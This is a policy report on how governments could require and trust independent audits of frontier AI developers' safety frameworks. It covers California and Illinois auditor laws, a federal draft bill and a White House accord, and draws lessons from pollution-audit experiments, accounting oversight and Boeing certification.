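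Unlike the other bodies, certification bodies are supervised by an accreditor, which can withdraw its recognition. This advantage does not apply to safety frameworks until someone writes a standard to certify against. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed a law in September on standards for independent verification organizations. The law may eventually provide such a standard.

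### Where AVERI fits

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), released alongside it, sets out the plan for four assurance levels and has more than 30 co-authors besides Brundage. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that AVERI is a think tank and is not interested in conducting audits itself. He was slightly less firm in his own announcement, *The Launch of AVERI*, where he wrote that "we're not trying to be the auditors exactly" and mentioned plans for pilot audits with companies. AVERI therefore develops the practice of auditing and may run pilots, but an agency could not hire it to check a supplier.

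Besides the assurance levels, AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed one that would specify, for example, when auditors should see information about training. He also favours audit requirements in government purchasing for areas like health and defence, so AVERI is both an advocate of the proposal and a source of expertise on it.

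At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff for two years. Its donors include the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI developers. No donor provides a majority of its funding. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance and writes standards that auditors would check, so it stands to gain if audits spread. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free use of their models. These ties are fairly mild for a think tank, but an auditor would have to disclose them and perhaps give up the free access.

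### Are there enough people?

METR's 2025 list has twelve developers with published frameworks, but a government could start with six. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names five that had recently updated their frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and says the frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. The sixth could be Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISSI.

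Apollo is using six people for four months to study one kind of risk at one company. A check of a whole framework would also cover biological and cyber risks, weight security and governance. If that takes twelve people four months, it would use four person-years of work and cost $1 million at $250,000 per person per year, which matches the lower end of what Brundage and colleagues expect for AAL-2. If certificates also expire after six months, and the second check each year is a renewal needing a quarter of the effort, verifying each developer would occupy five people full-time.

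| Developers | One full check and one short renewal a year | Two full checks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 people | 48 people |
| 12 | 60 people | 96 people |

These figures are rough and leave out training, security clearances and people who can't check a former employer. The team might also need to be larger. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team must mirror the development team role for role. Any role missing from the audit team is one it can't audit, he told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

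No published count of qualified verifiers is known. The nearest figure, a poor one, comes from the documentary *The AI Doc*. Tom's Guide cites it as saying that fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety, while more than 20,000 work on artificial general intelligence. Broader definitions would give a higher count, but many of those people work for developers or do research unrelated to auditing. If the figure is even roughly right, checking twelve developers could occupy a third of the field. Evaluators also compete for staff with the companies they check, which can pay far more.

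Money is a smaller obstacle. Assigning five people to each of twelve developers would cost about $15 million a year, which is trivial for the companies but more than CAISSI's entire budget.

The shortage looks less severe once the work is divided by skill. Checking dates, approvals and access lists doesn't require a specialist in frontier models. Brundage proposes "dream teams" that combine people from an audit firm, a security-testing firm, a safety nonprofit and perhaps a university. If specialists made up a third of each team, twelve developers would need about 20 specialists, which seems achievable within a year or two. He also warns against auditors producing low-grade audits to meet unrealistic deadlines. A purchasing rule that covered all twelve developers from the start would encourage this, so it makes sense to begin with the six.

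### Splitting the work

Government bodies are best at tests that need classified knowledge, and private verifiers are better placed to check how a company behaves, so a sensible rule would use both.

For biological weapons, a government laboratory could test the model without its filters, using information about pathogens that no private firm should hold. It would then give the verifier a short unclassified statement of the model version, the date, and whether the results broadly agreed with the developer's own. The verifier would confirm that the developer had run the tests its framework promised, sent the government the same model it later released, and added the required safeguards. Testing for cyber risks could work the same way. Executive Order 14409 lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which might permit this kind of sharing.

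The private verifier should also be responsible for models that the company uses only internally. The government's early access begins shortly before release, so both bodies could otherwise miss problems from months earlier.

Secrecy makes the handover harder. If the government says only that a model fell below a classified threshold, the verifier can't tell how far below, and so can't judge whether the developer's safety margin was adequate. A few staff with security clearances at each verifier would help, because they could read the full result and use it in forming their opinion without publishing it.

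The government may also fail to complete its tests. Hyperdimensional cites reports that CAISI's staff were under a stop-work order for much of the spring, and a purchasing rule that required a CAISI test would have blocked sales during that time. The rule should therefore let the verifier issue a certificate without the government's result, provided the certificate says that it is missing. The agency could then decide whether the purchase can go ahead. A purchase for the California department's letters probably could, but one for a military network might have to wait.

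## Which laws and agreements now create or require AI auditors?

A government buyer would have fewer rules to write if another law already defined who counts as a verifier and what a developer must show them. Three state laws signed since July 2026 deal with parts of this. Two in California set up ways to recognize AI auditors, and one in Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. A draft bill in Congress would do both, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors voluntarily.

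### Fathom's model

California's legislation and the federal draft both use the term "independent verification organization" (IVO). The term is part of a model promoted by Fathom, a nonprofit funded by philanthropy that takes no corporate donations.

Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* divides oversight between a government and private experts. After listening to the public, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of some risk. It also licenses independent verification organizations (IVOs), which must be independent of the industry. Each IVO writes its own technical criteria for whether a company has done enough to reach those outcomes, then checks the models of companies that apply. A company that passes gets a seal of approval, and the government can add some protection against lawsuits. A model loses its seal if it falls below the standard,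 and IVOs that don't stay independent of the industry lose their licences.

Suppose California set the goal that no AI model should give a novice significant help with making a pathogen. One IVO might test models with their filters off, while another might attack the filters and study how the company monitors them. Both would serve the state's goal, and either could change its tests as models improved without waiting for the legislature. Fathom considers this speed a main advantage over ordinary regulation.

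Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the builder, the tester and the standard-setter as three separate entities. But the tester, an independent verification organization (IVO), also helps set the standard, because it decides what it takes to meet the government's goal. IVOs would compete for customers, so a developer could choose the one with the easiest criteria unless the government was good at spotting lax criteria.

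An IVO in this model judges whether a company's measures are adequate to achieve a public goal. It could award the seal without checking whether the company followed its own safety framework, so a buyer who cared about adherence would have to ask for that check separately. Participation is also voluntary, so a developer that expects to fail can stay away. Fathom leaves open what the reward for taking part should be but suggests legal protection as one possibility. Government contracts could be another. Fathom also wants states to recognize each other's standards, much as they do with drivers' licences, which would let one check satisfy buyers in many states.

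### Certifying the verifier or obliging the developer

A law can certify verifiers, so that others know which ones to trust, or it can require developers to be checked. A purchasing rule already requires the check and mainly lacks a way to tell good verifiers from bad ones. A law that only certifies verifiers, without requiring anything of developers, may therefore be more useful to a buyer than it seems.

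| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) | Great American AI Act (draft) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifies or obliges? | Certifies verifiers | Registers verifiers | Obliges developers | Would do both | Developers promise |
| Companies covered | Any that volunteer | Any that have a covered audit | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Six signatories |
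| What is checked | Risks of an AI system or model | Controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance with duties on frameworks and reports | Compliance with the framework, and adequacy of safeguards | Model safety |
| Who may check | Auditors that the state designates | Registered auditors | A competent third party without a financial interest | Licensed IVOs | An external auditor |
| What is published | The state's criteria for IVOs | Details of each auditor | A summary and a redacted audit report | Frameworks and risk reports | No known requirement |
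| Penalty | Loss of designation | Removal from the registry | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to $1 million, by one unofficial account | None |
| Start | Criteria due by 1 May 2027 | Registry by 1 December 2027, compulsory from 2029 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Not enacted | Auditors by 31 December 2026 |

### California's two laws

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law makes California's Government Operations Agency responsible for accrediting auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs).

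The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires an applicant to submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant employs enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from a company at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, and these must take account of false statements in audit reports and cybersecurity lapses.

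No company has to hire an IVO. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls its framework voluntary. The final Senate vote was 37 to 0, perhaps partly because the law requires so little of developers. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that several of them fought the bill fiercely and Newsom vetoed it.

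SB 813 also omits much of what makes Fathom's model work. The agency must convene working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts, to help identify standards, but the law doesn't require the state to set safety outcomes. Companies also gain little from a good audit result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that the developer was audited under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

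An earlier version of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have benefited developers much more. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. That version also required each certifying body to have a plan for specific dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and the theft or escape of a model. The final text refers only to "the risks posed by an AI system or model", so an expert on biased hiring software might qualify as an IVO. A buyer worried about severe risk should therefore check an IVO's expertise, and the state could help by listing each IVO's specialities.

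AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a public registry of AI auditors. Registration requires less than designation. An auditor submits its contact details, a description of its services in up to 500 words, any certifications it holds, and its standard audit procedure, and the state issues it a registration number. The state does not have to test the auditor's competence first, so the California department should not treat the number as evidence that an auditor can judge a biological-weapons test.

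The rules on how registered auditors work are more valuable. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the audit report must cover:

- the scope, objectives and results, with the documents needed to support them;
- any deficiencies, and measures that would reasonably fix them;
- whether the company has implemented and adhered to its internal safety standards, as far as the audit covers them;
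- anything in scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in its access or evidence.

The third item is a check of adherence. The last item would help a buyer at least as much, because it stops an auditor from letting readers assume that the auditor saw everything.

Registered auditors may not audit their own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgment. They may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply as soon as their work on it ends.

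Licensed accountants count as meeting the rules on reports and independence if they cover the required subject matter and follow their own profession's standards. The state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This arrangement makes it easy for large audit firms to enter the market, but it doesn't give them expertise in frontier models.

The law requires the auditor to give its report to the company it audited but does not require either of them to publish it, so a purchasing office would have to ask for a copy. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. It can also refer the case to the state's attorney general.

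The law is less clear about which checks of a safety framework it covers. A "covered AI audit" examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so an audit of whether a developer does so probably counts. Audits of voluntary policies are probably not covered, and Anthropic treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A buyer who wanted that policy checked could write AB 1405's rules into the contract.

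### Illinois's annual audit

Of the two states, only Illinois requires developers to have an audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, its audit requirement starts a year later, and it draws heavily on the California and New York frontier AI laws. It covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

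Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires such a company to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the section on safety frameworks. That section requires the company to write, publish and follow a framework, so the audit covers whether the company does what its framework says. The auditor must report whether the company "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have been given the power to do the job. Safety frameworks are often vague on this last point.

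The auditor doesn't have to judge the framework's quality. The law requires the framework to address ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally. It sets no acceptable level of risk for any of them, so a weak framework can still receive a clean report.

The law bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, but does not define "financial interest". A developer that owned shares in its auditor would clearly break this rule. The rule is less clear about a firm in Accenture's position, which has a joint business group with Anthropic and also does evaluation work for it. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with experts on frontier safety. No state body approves the choice in advance, so the developer initially decides whether its auditor is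 competent.

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the law. The developer may make the auditor read these materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The act's access provisions do not mention staff interviews, attacks on filters or use of the model itself. An auditor could argue that some of these are necessary under generally accepted auditing standards, which the act requires it to follow. But a developer that wanted a cheap audit could offer little besides documents, and the audit would then be closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2.

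Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what is needed to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Even the state's attorney general appears to be entitled only to a redacted version. The report must name the people who worked on the audit and state their conflicts of interest, methods and the kind of information they reviewed. Buyers in any state will be able to read this information for free.

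The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and a company breaking its own framework. Private citizens cannot sue under the act. The duties to have a framework and to be audited begin on the same day, so the first auditors will have little or no record under the Illinois law to examine, and useful reports may not appear until late 2028.

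Illinois also lets a developer comply by following a federal rule instead, once the state has designated one as equivalent. The federal rule must require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's, so a voluntary commitment to the White House presumably wouldn't qualify.

### The draft in Congress

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte invited comments on the draft before its formal introduction.

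The 269-page draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and retain a licensed IVO, Cybersecurity Dive reports. CAISSI would license the IVOs. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, an IVO would review whether the company complies with its own framework and whether its measures against risk are adequate. None of the enacted laws requires both reviews. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists a definition of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which suggests that the sponsors saw the need for a standard for judging adequacy. Its usefulness would depend on how precisely the final text defined it.

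*Great American AI Act*, a guide for software buyers on the website AI Tool Briefing, describes audits twice a year, full access to records, staff and systems, and penalties of up to $1 million. These details need confirmation. If they are correct, the federal audit would go deeper than the Illinois one and happen often enough to support six-month certificates.

CAISSI could not do this job on its present budget. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, ten times the present amount, and give CAISSI special powers to hire technical experts, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Licensing would also give the administration power over who may audit the developers, including some with which it has been in open conflict.

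Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with state laws, notes that it would also restrict the states for three years. Depending on the final wording, that could suspend the Illinois audit just as the first reports come in. A purchasing rule based on Illinois's law would have to account for that possibility.

The two sponsors have since introduced the part on audits and transparency reports as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. As of early December, the bill is not known to have passed either chamber. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

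### California's order of September and report of November

California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, dated 18 September, moves up deadlines in SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Newsom had signed nine days earlier. The Government Operations Agency must now publish the requirements and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, and open the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029, so for about a year California buyers will be able to find registered auditors, but unregistered ones will still be free to sell the same service.

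The May deadline is for the criteria and application procedures. The agency must then receive and judge applications, so it will probably designate the first IVO later in 2027 at the earliest.

The order also asked the agency to recommend changes to state law by 16 November. One possible change would place designated IVOs inside the laboratories of large developers for periodic audits. Another would have the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that state law requires independently verified, under standards "determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization". This would be very close to the purchasing proposal, except that it would apply to every large developer, whether or not it sold to the state. Oddly, the wording lets a verifier decide which standard is good enough. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom issues executive order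 to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), also mentions a proposal for third parties to write the companies' safety plans. A third party could hardly be independent when checking a plan it wrote, and AB 1405 forbids registered auditors to evaluate their own work.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, presents recommendations that the agency prepared with four outside experts. Under these recommendations, the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency, adds that licensed IVOs would turn the standards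 into test procedures and give state regulators their unredacted findings. The recommendations restore the public goal-setting that SB 813 left out and drop the voluntary part of Fathom's model.

The recommendations would also make it harder for developers to pick a friendly auditor. The state would license IVOs and could revoke the licences of any that lacked independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It would also consider having officials assign auditors to companies. A METR staff member had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Under a purchasing rule, the agency could likewise choose the verifier from a list and bill the developer.

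Neither document creates a purchasing condition. The September order mentions purchasing only in its preamble, which refers to Executive Order N-5-26 and the state's earlier buying guidelines. None of the recommendations in the November release, or in CalMatters' account of the report, would make state contracts depend on verification. The state's work on purchasing and its work on audits have run in parallel, although the same agency was involved in both. If the legislature required audits of all large developers, a separate purchasing condition would add much less in California, except for buyers who wanted a deeper check.

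All of this needs legislation, and lawmakers could propose new bills from 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, supported funding for the state's public computing project during his campaign, but that is one of the report's lesser recommendations and is weak evidence of his view on mandatory audits. Both of the faster deadlines fall in his term, and he could withdraw the order. The agency would then have until 1 January 2028 for the IVO criteria and 1 January 2029 for the registry.

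### The White House accord

The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, which should put auditors in place sooner than any of the laws will. On 3 December the White House announced a second milestone, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

An auditor hired in December would start work a month before the minimum standards were due, and until then would have to rely on the company's own framework or on terms agreed privately with the company. Anthropic and OpenAI could perhaps meet the first milestone by naming evaluators who already work inside their offices. A company without such an arrangement could sign a contract within four weeks, but that is far too short for an audit.

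The accord has no known rules for auditors. By contrast, SB 813 requires the state to consider an IVO's expertise, and the Illinois act bars financial interests and requires companies to publish a redacted report. Under the accord, a company could appoint a firm that depends on it for other business, limit the firm to a few documents, keep the result to itself, and still truthfully say that it had an external auditor.

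A defender of the accord could reply that speed matters more for now. The Illinois audits are more than a year away, and verifiers have learned most of what they know about working inside a developer from voluntary arrangements. The minimum standards might also turn out to cover auditors. These are fair arguments for the accord as a trial run, but they don't help a purchasing officer, who couldn't tell a serious audit from a token one unless the companies chose to publish the terms. As of early December, the White House is not known to have published qualifications for the auditors in response to the criticism.

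### What a purchasing rule could rely on

No buyer can rely on any of these schemes yet. California has designated no IVOs, Illinois's audits haven't begun, and the federal bill may have to start again in a new Congress. But a purchasing rule written in 2027 could use much of the auditing system that the state laws set up.

SB 813 is the best basis for deciding who may verify. A California agency could accept certificates only from a designated independent verification organization (IVO), which would spare each department from having to judge auditors itself. The law does not require developers to engage an IVO to operate in the state, but it doesn't appear to stop an agency from setting that condition for its own purchases. The agency would still have to check that the IVO knew about severe risks and about auditing companies as well as testing models.

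AB 1405 has the better rules for the audit report. An agency can copy them into a contract without waiting for the registry, and apply them to voluntary policies that the law may not cover. The clause on gaps in evidence and access belongs in any contract of this kind.

From 2028 the Illinois audit will supply the thing buyers most need, an actual report on whether a developer followed its framework. The developer has to pay for it anyway, so asking for a copy costs almost nothing. SB 813 encourages similar reuse by telling the agency to let existing audits count towards its requirements where practicable. The California department could ask a bidder for its latest Illinois report and accept it if a designated IVO had carried out the audit. It should then ask for three additions:

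- a statement of which framework and which model versions the audit covered, with a supplement for any voluntary safety policy outside its scope;
- enough testing and interviewing to reach AAL-2;
- a short update if the report is more than six months old.

Higher-risk purchases would need a fourth addition, an opinion on whether the framework is adequate, because neither California nor Illinois currently requires one. The federal draft would require one, and its licensed IVOs could eventually replace most of this patchwork. A federal agency could also read the Illinois reports, though the present administration seems unlikely to write a state's AI law into federal contracts.

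Until the Illinois reports arrive, the accord's auditors may be the only ones at some developers. A buyer could ask developers for these auditors' contracts and findings and give some preference to those that answer well, without making a good answer a condition of purchase.

Whichever scheme it uses, the rule should describe the audit it requires instead of only naming a statute, because Congress could displace the Illinois law and a new governor could slow the California schedule. Illinois's provision on federal rules offers a model, since it accepts any audit whose requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. A similar clause would let the California department accept a report made under Illinois law in 2028, and later one from a federally licensed IVO, without rewriting its contracts.

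## What keeps a verifier honest when the company pays?

A developer that hires its own verifier can pick one that is easy to please, and the verifier knows it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. This can distort the result even if nobody lies, because a verifier can accept a thin explanation or call a serious gap minor. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the lawmakers behind California's auditor laws, raised this conflict of interest with Jefferson Public Radio in October.

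Credit ratings show how badly company-paid verification can go. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade packages of loans. If an agency wouldn't give a package the top grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. In the opinion piece *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl expects independent verification organizations to have the same problem, and points out that the rating agencies had government certification too.

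AI developers already have some control over the people who check them. In many cases, OpenAI approves each member of its outside assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI. Terms also differ between assessors, so an assessor that asks for a lot can see that others accepted less.

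### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could check the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. Even so, plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

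Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
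- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

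Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors at those plants had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles from boiler chimneys, they had reported 93% of plants as compliant, but 59% of the repeat readings were over the limit. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would look plausible without attracting attention.

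Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. About six months after the last audits, the plants in it also polluted less than those under the old system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for them. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

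### What caused the gain, and what might not transfer

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But the gain didn't depend on finding better auditors, because audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. The bonuses probably helped, since reported pollution jumped when they began, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't randomize the bonuses separately.

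Duflo and colleagues argue that the reform's parts depend on each other. An auditor could pocket the higher fee without doing better work if there were no back-checks, and would still gain from a reputation for leniency if it were not randomly assigned. The old system limited repeat audits and threatened auditors with decertification, but that had not been enough.

In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now picks the auditor and the plant pays a fixed cost. So a company can pay for its audit without choosing the auditor or bargaining over the fee. The experiment tested a slightly different arrangement, in which the central pool held money raised for the study. India's national rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit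 Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the rules don't mention the conflict of interest in how auditors are paid.

Two chemists who sample the same wastewater in Gujarat should get similar numbers, but two AI experts can honestly disagree about whether a biological-weapons test was hard enough. Back-checks would work well for test dates, access logs and alerts, but poorly for opinions on adequacy. Gujarat also had more than 30 audit firms available each year, and each audit took about three days. There are far fewer AI verifiers, and they need months to understand a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about the client is expensive.

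The gain from reform might also be smaller for AI. Many of Gujarat's auditors were fabricating data, and there is no evidence that AI verifiers do anything similar. METR has twice disputed Anthropic's reasoning in public. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can do more to keep auditors honest in a market with few firms, but they think US history shows that it isn't enough without oversight. They cite a study of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

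The plants cleaned up because a regulator could shut them down, whereas under a purchasing rule a developer risks losing only its government contracts.

### Lessons from accounting and aviation

The energy company Enron collapsed in the early 2000s after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, overlooked signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen was also earning millions in consulting fees from Enron. In 2002 Congress restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their clients. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, inspects auditors' work and sets fines. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted a rule requiring companies to change auditors regularly,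 but Congress did not adopt one.

Public inspection seems to work better than leaving auditors to police themselves. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* found that the board's reports could be used to tell good auditors from poor ones, and found no evidence that the profession's own peer reviews could. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (Defond and Lennox, 2017) found that auditors became more willing to criticize clients' internal controls after inspectors reported more deficiencies in internal control audits.

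But auditors can also respond to inspection in unhelpful ways. Audit quality fell in the year after an inspection that found nothing wrong, according to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly*, possibly because a pass makes inspectors less likely to check the same client's audit again the next year. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Accuracy of Accounting Estimates?* found that banks' estimates of loan losses became more cautious and less accurate as inspectors criticized them more. An AI verifier might similarly protect itself by calling every borderline model dangerous, which would make its certificates less informative.

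Inspectors can also become lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) casts doubt on whether better auditing explains a recent sharp fall in the deficiencies inspectors found at the four largest audit firms.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let some Boeing employees check on its behalf that the company's designs met FAA requirements. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did these checks. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Four such employees knew that a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond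 when the plane's new flight-control software activated unexpectedly. The pilot had found the situation "catastrophic", but the committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.

Evaluators who work inside an AI company are in a better position because the company doesn't employ them. But they still depend on it for access, so they should be required to report serious findings directly to a public body, and protected when they do. The public body also has to act on those reports. The committee found cases where FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing.

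### Rules for AI verifiers

The table turns these lessons into rules for a purchasing condition. The time limits and amounts are illustrative.

| Issue | Rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A public body draws the verifier at random from a list of qualified ones | The winner may know the company less well than its rivals do |
| Payment | The developer pays a fixed fee to the public body, which pays the verifier | Officials have to estimate the work in advance |
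| Rotation | A new verifier takes over after three years | The developer loses a verifier that has learned its systems |
| Cooling-off | Verifier staff wait a year before joining a developer they checked, and former employees wait a year before checking it | Verifiers have to pay more to attract staff |
| Equity and consulting | People who grade findings own no shares in AI developers, and their firm sells the developer nothing else | Some experts and large firms drop out |
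| Liability | A verifier that knowingly or recklessly issues a false certificate pays up to five times its fee and leaves the list | Insurance costs more, and reports become more guarded |
| Inspection | Public inspectors repeat a random fifth of factual findings and review some of the opinions | The government needs skilled staff, and developers must admit more outsiders |

Random appointment matters most, because without it a verifier always has a reason to please the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI auditing, also describes significant benefits of having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor. The office buying the product should not choose the verifier, because officials who want a product quickly may prefer a lenient one. In California, the Government Operations Agency could make the appointment, since it will already have a list of designated verifiers.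 The developer could object to a team member for a stated reason, such as recent work for a competitor, but the team should not need its approval.

If each developer requires five full-time people, as estimated earlier, the fee would be about $1.25 million a year. Repeating a fifth of the work might add $250,000. If the fee is too low, verifiers will cut corners as Gujarat's auditors did, so the public body should pay extra when a verifier has to follow an unexpected lead. It could also pay a bonus for accurate facts, but not for opinions, because rewarding opinions would lead verifiers to guess what the inspector wanted to hear.

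Rotating verifiers is less urgent once the developer can't choose its own. A three-year term would cover about six certificates, enough to justify the effort of learning how the company works. A short overlap between the old and new verifiers would preserve some of that knowledge.

A longer cooling-off period would fill a gap in California's AB 1405, which lets auditors apply for a job at the developer as soon as their part in the audit ends. The ban on consulting would prevent Accenture from verifying Anthropic while the two run a joint business group, but Accenture could still verify a developer it had no such ties to.

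Liability helps keep a verifier honest, but it is not enough. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined just $745,000. On a $1.25 million fee, the table's cap would allow a penalty of $6.25 million, which might bankrupt a small nonprofit but would hardly compensate the victims of a major attack. A higher cap would drive away small verifiers, and those that stayed might fill their reports with disclaimers. Officials may also hesitate to remove a verifier from the list when there are only three or four.

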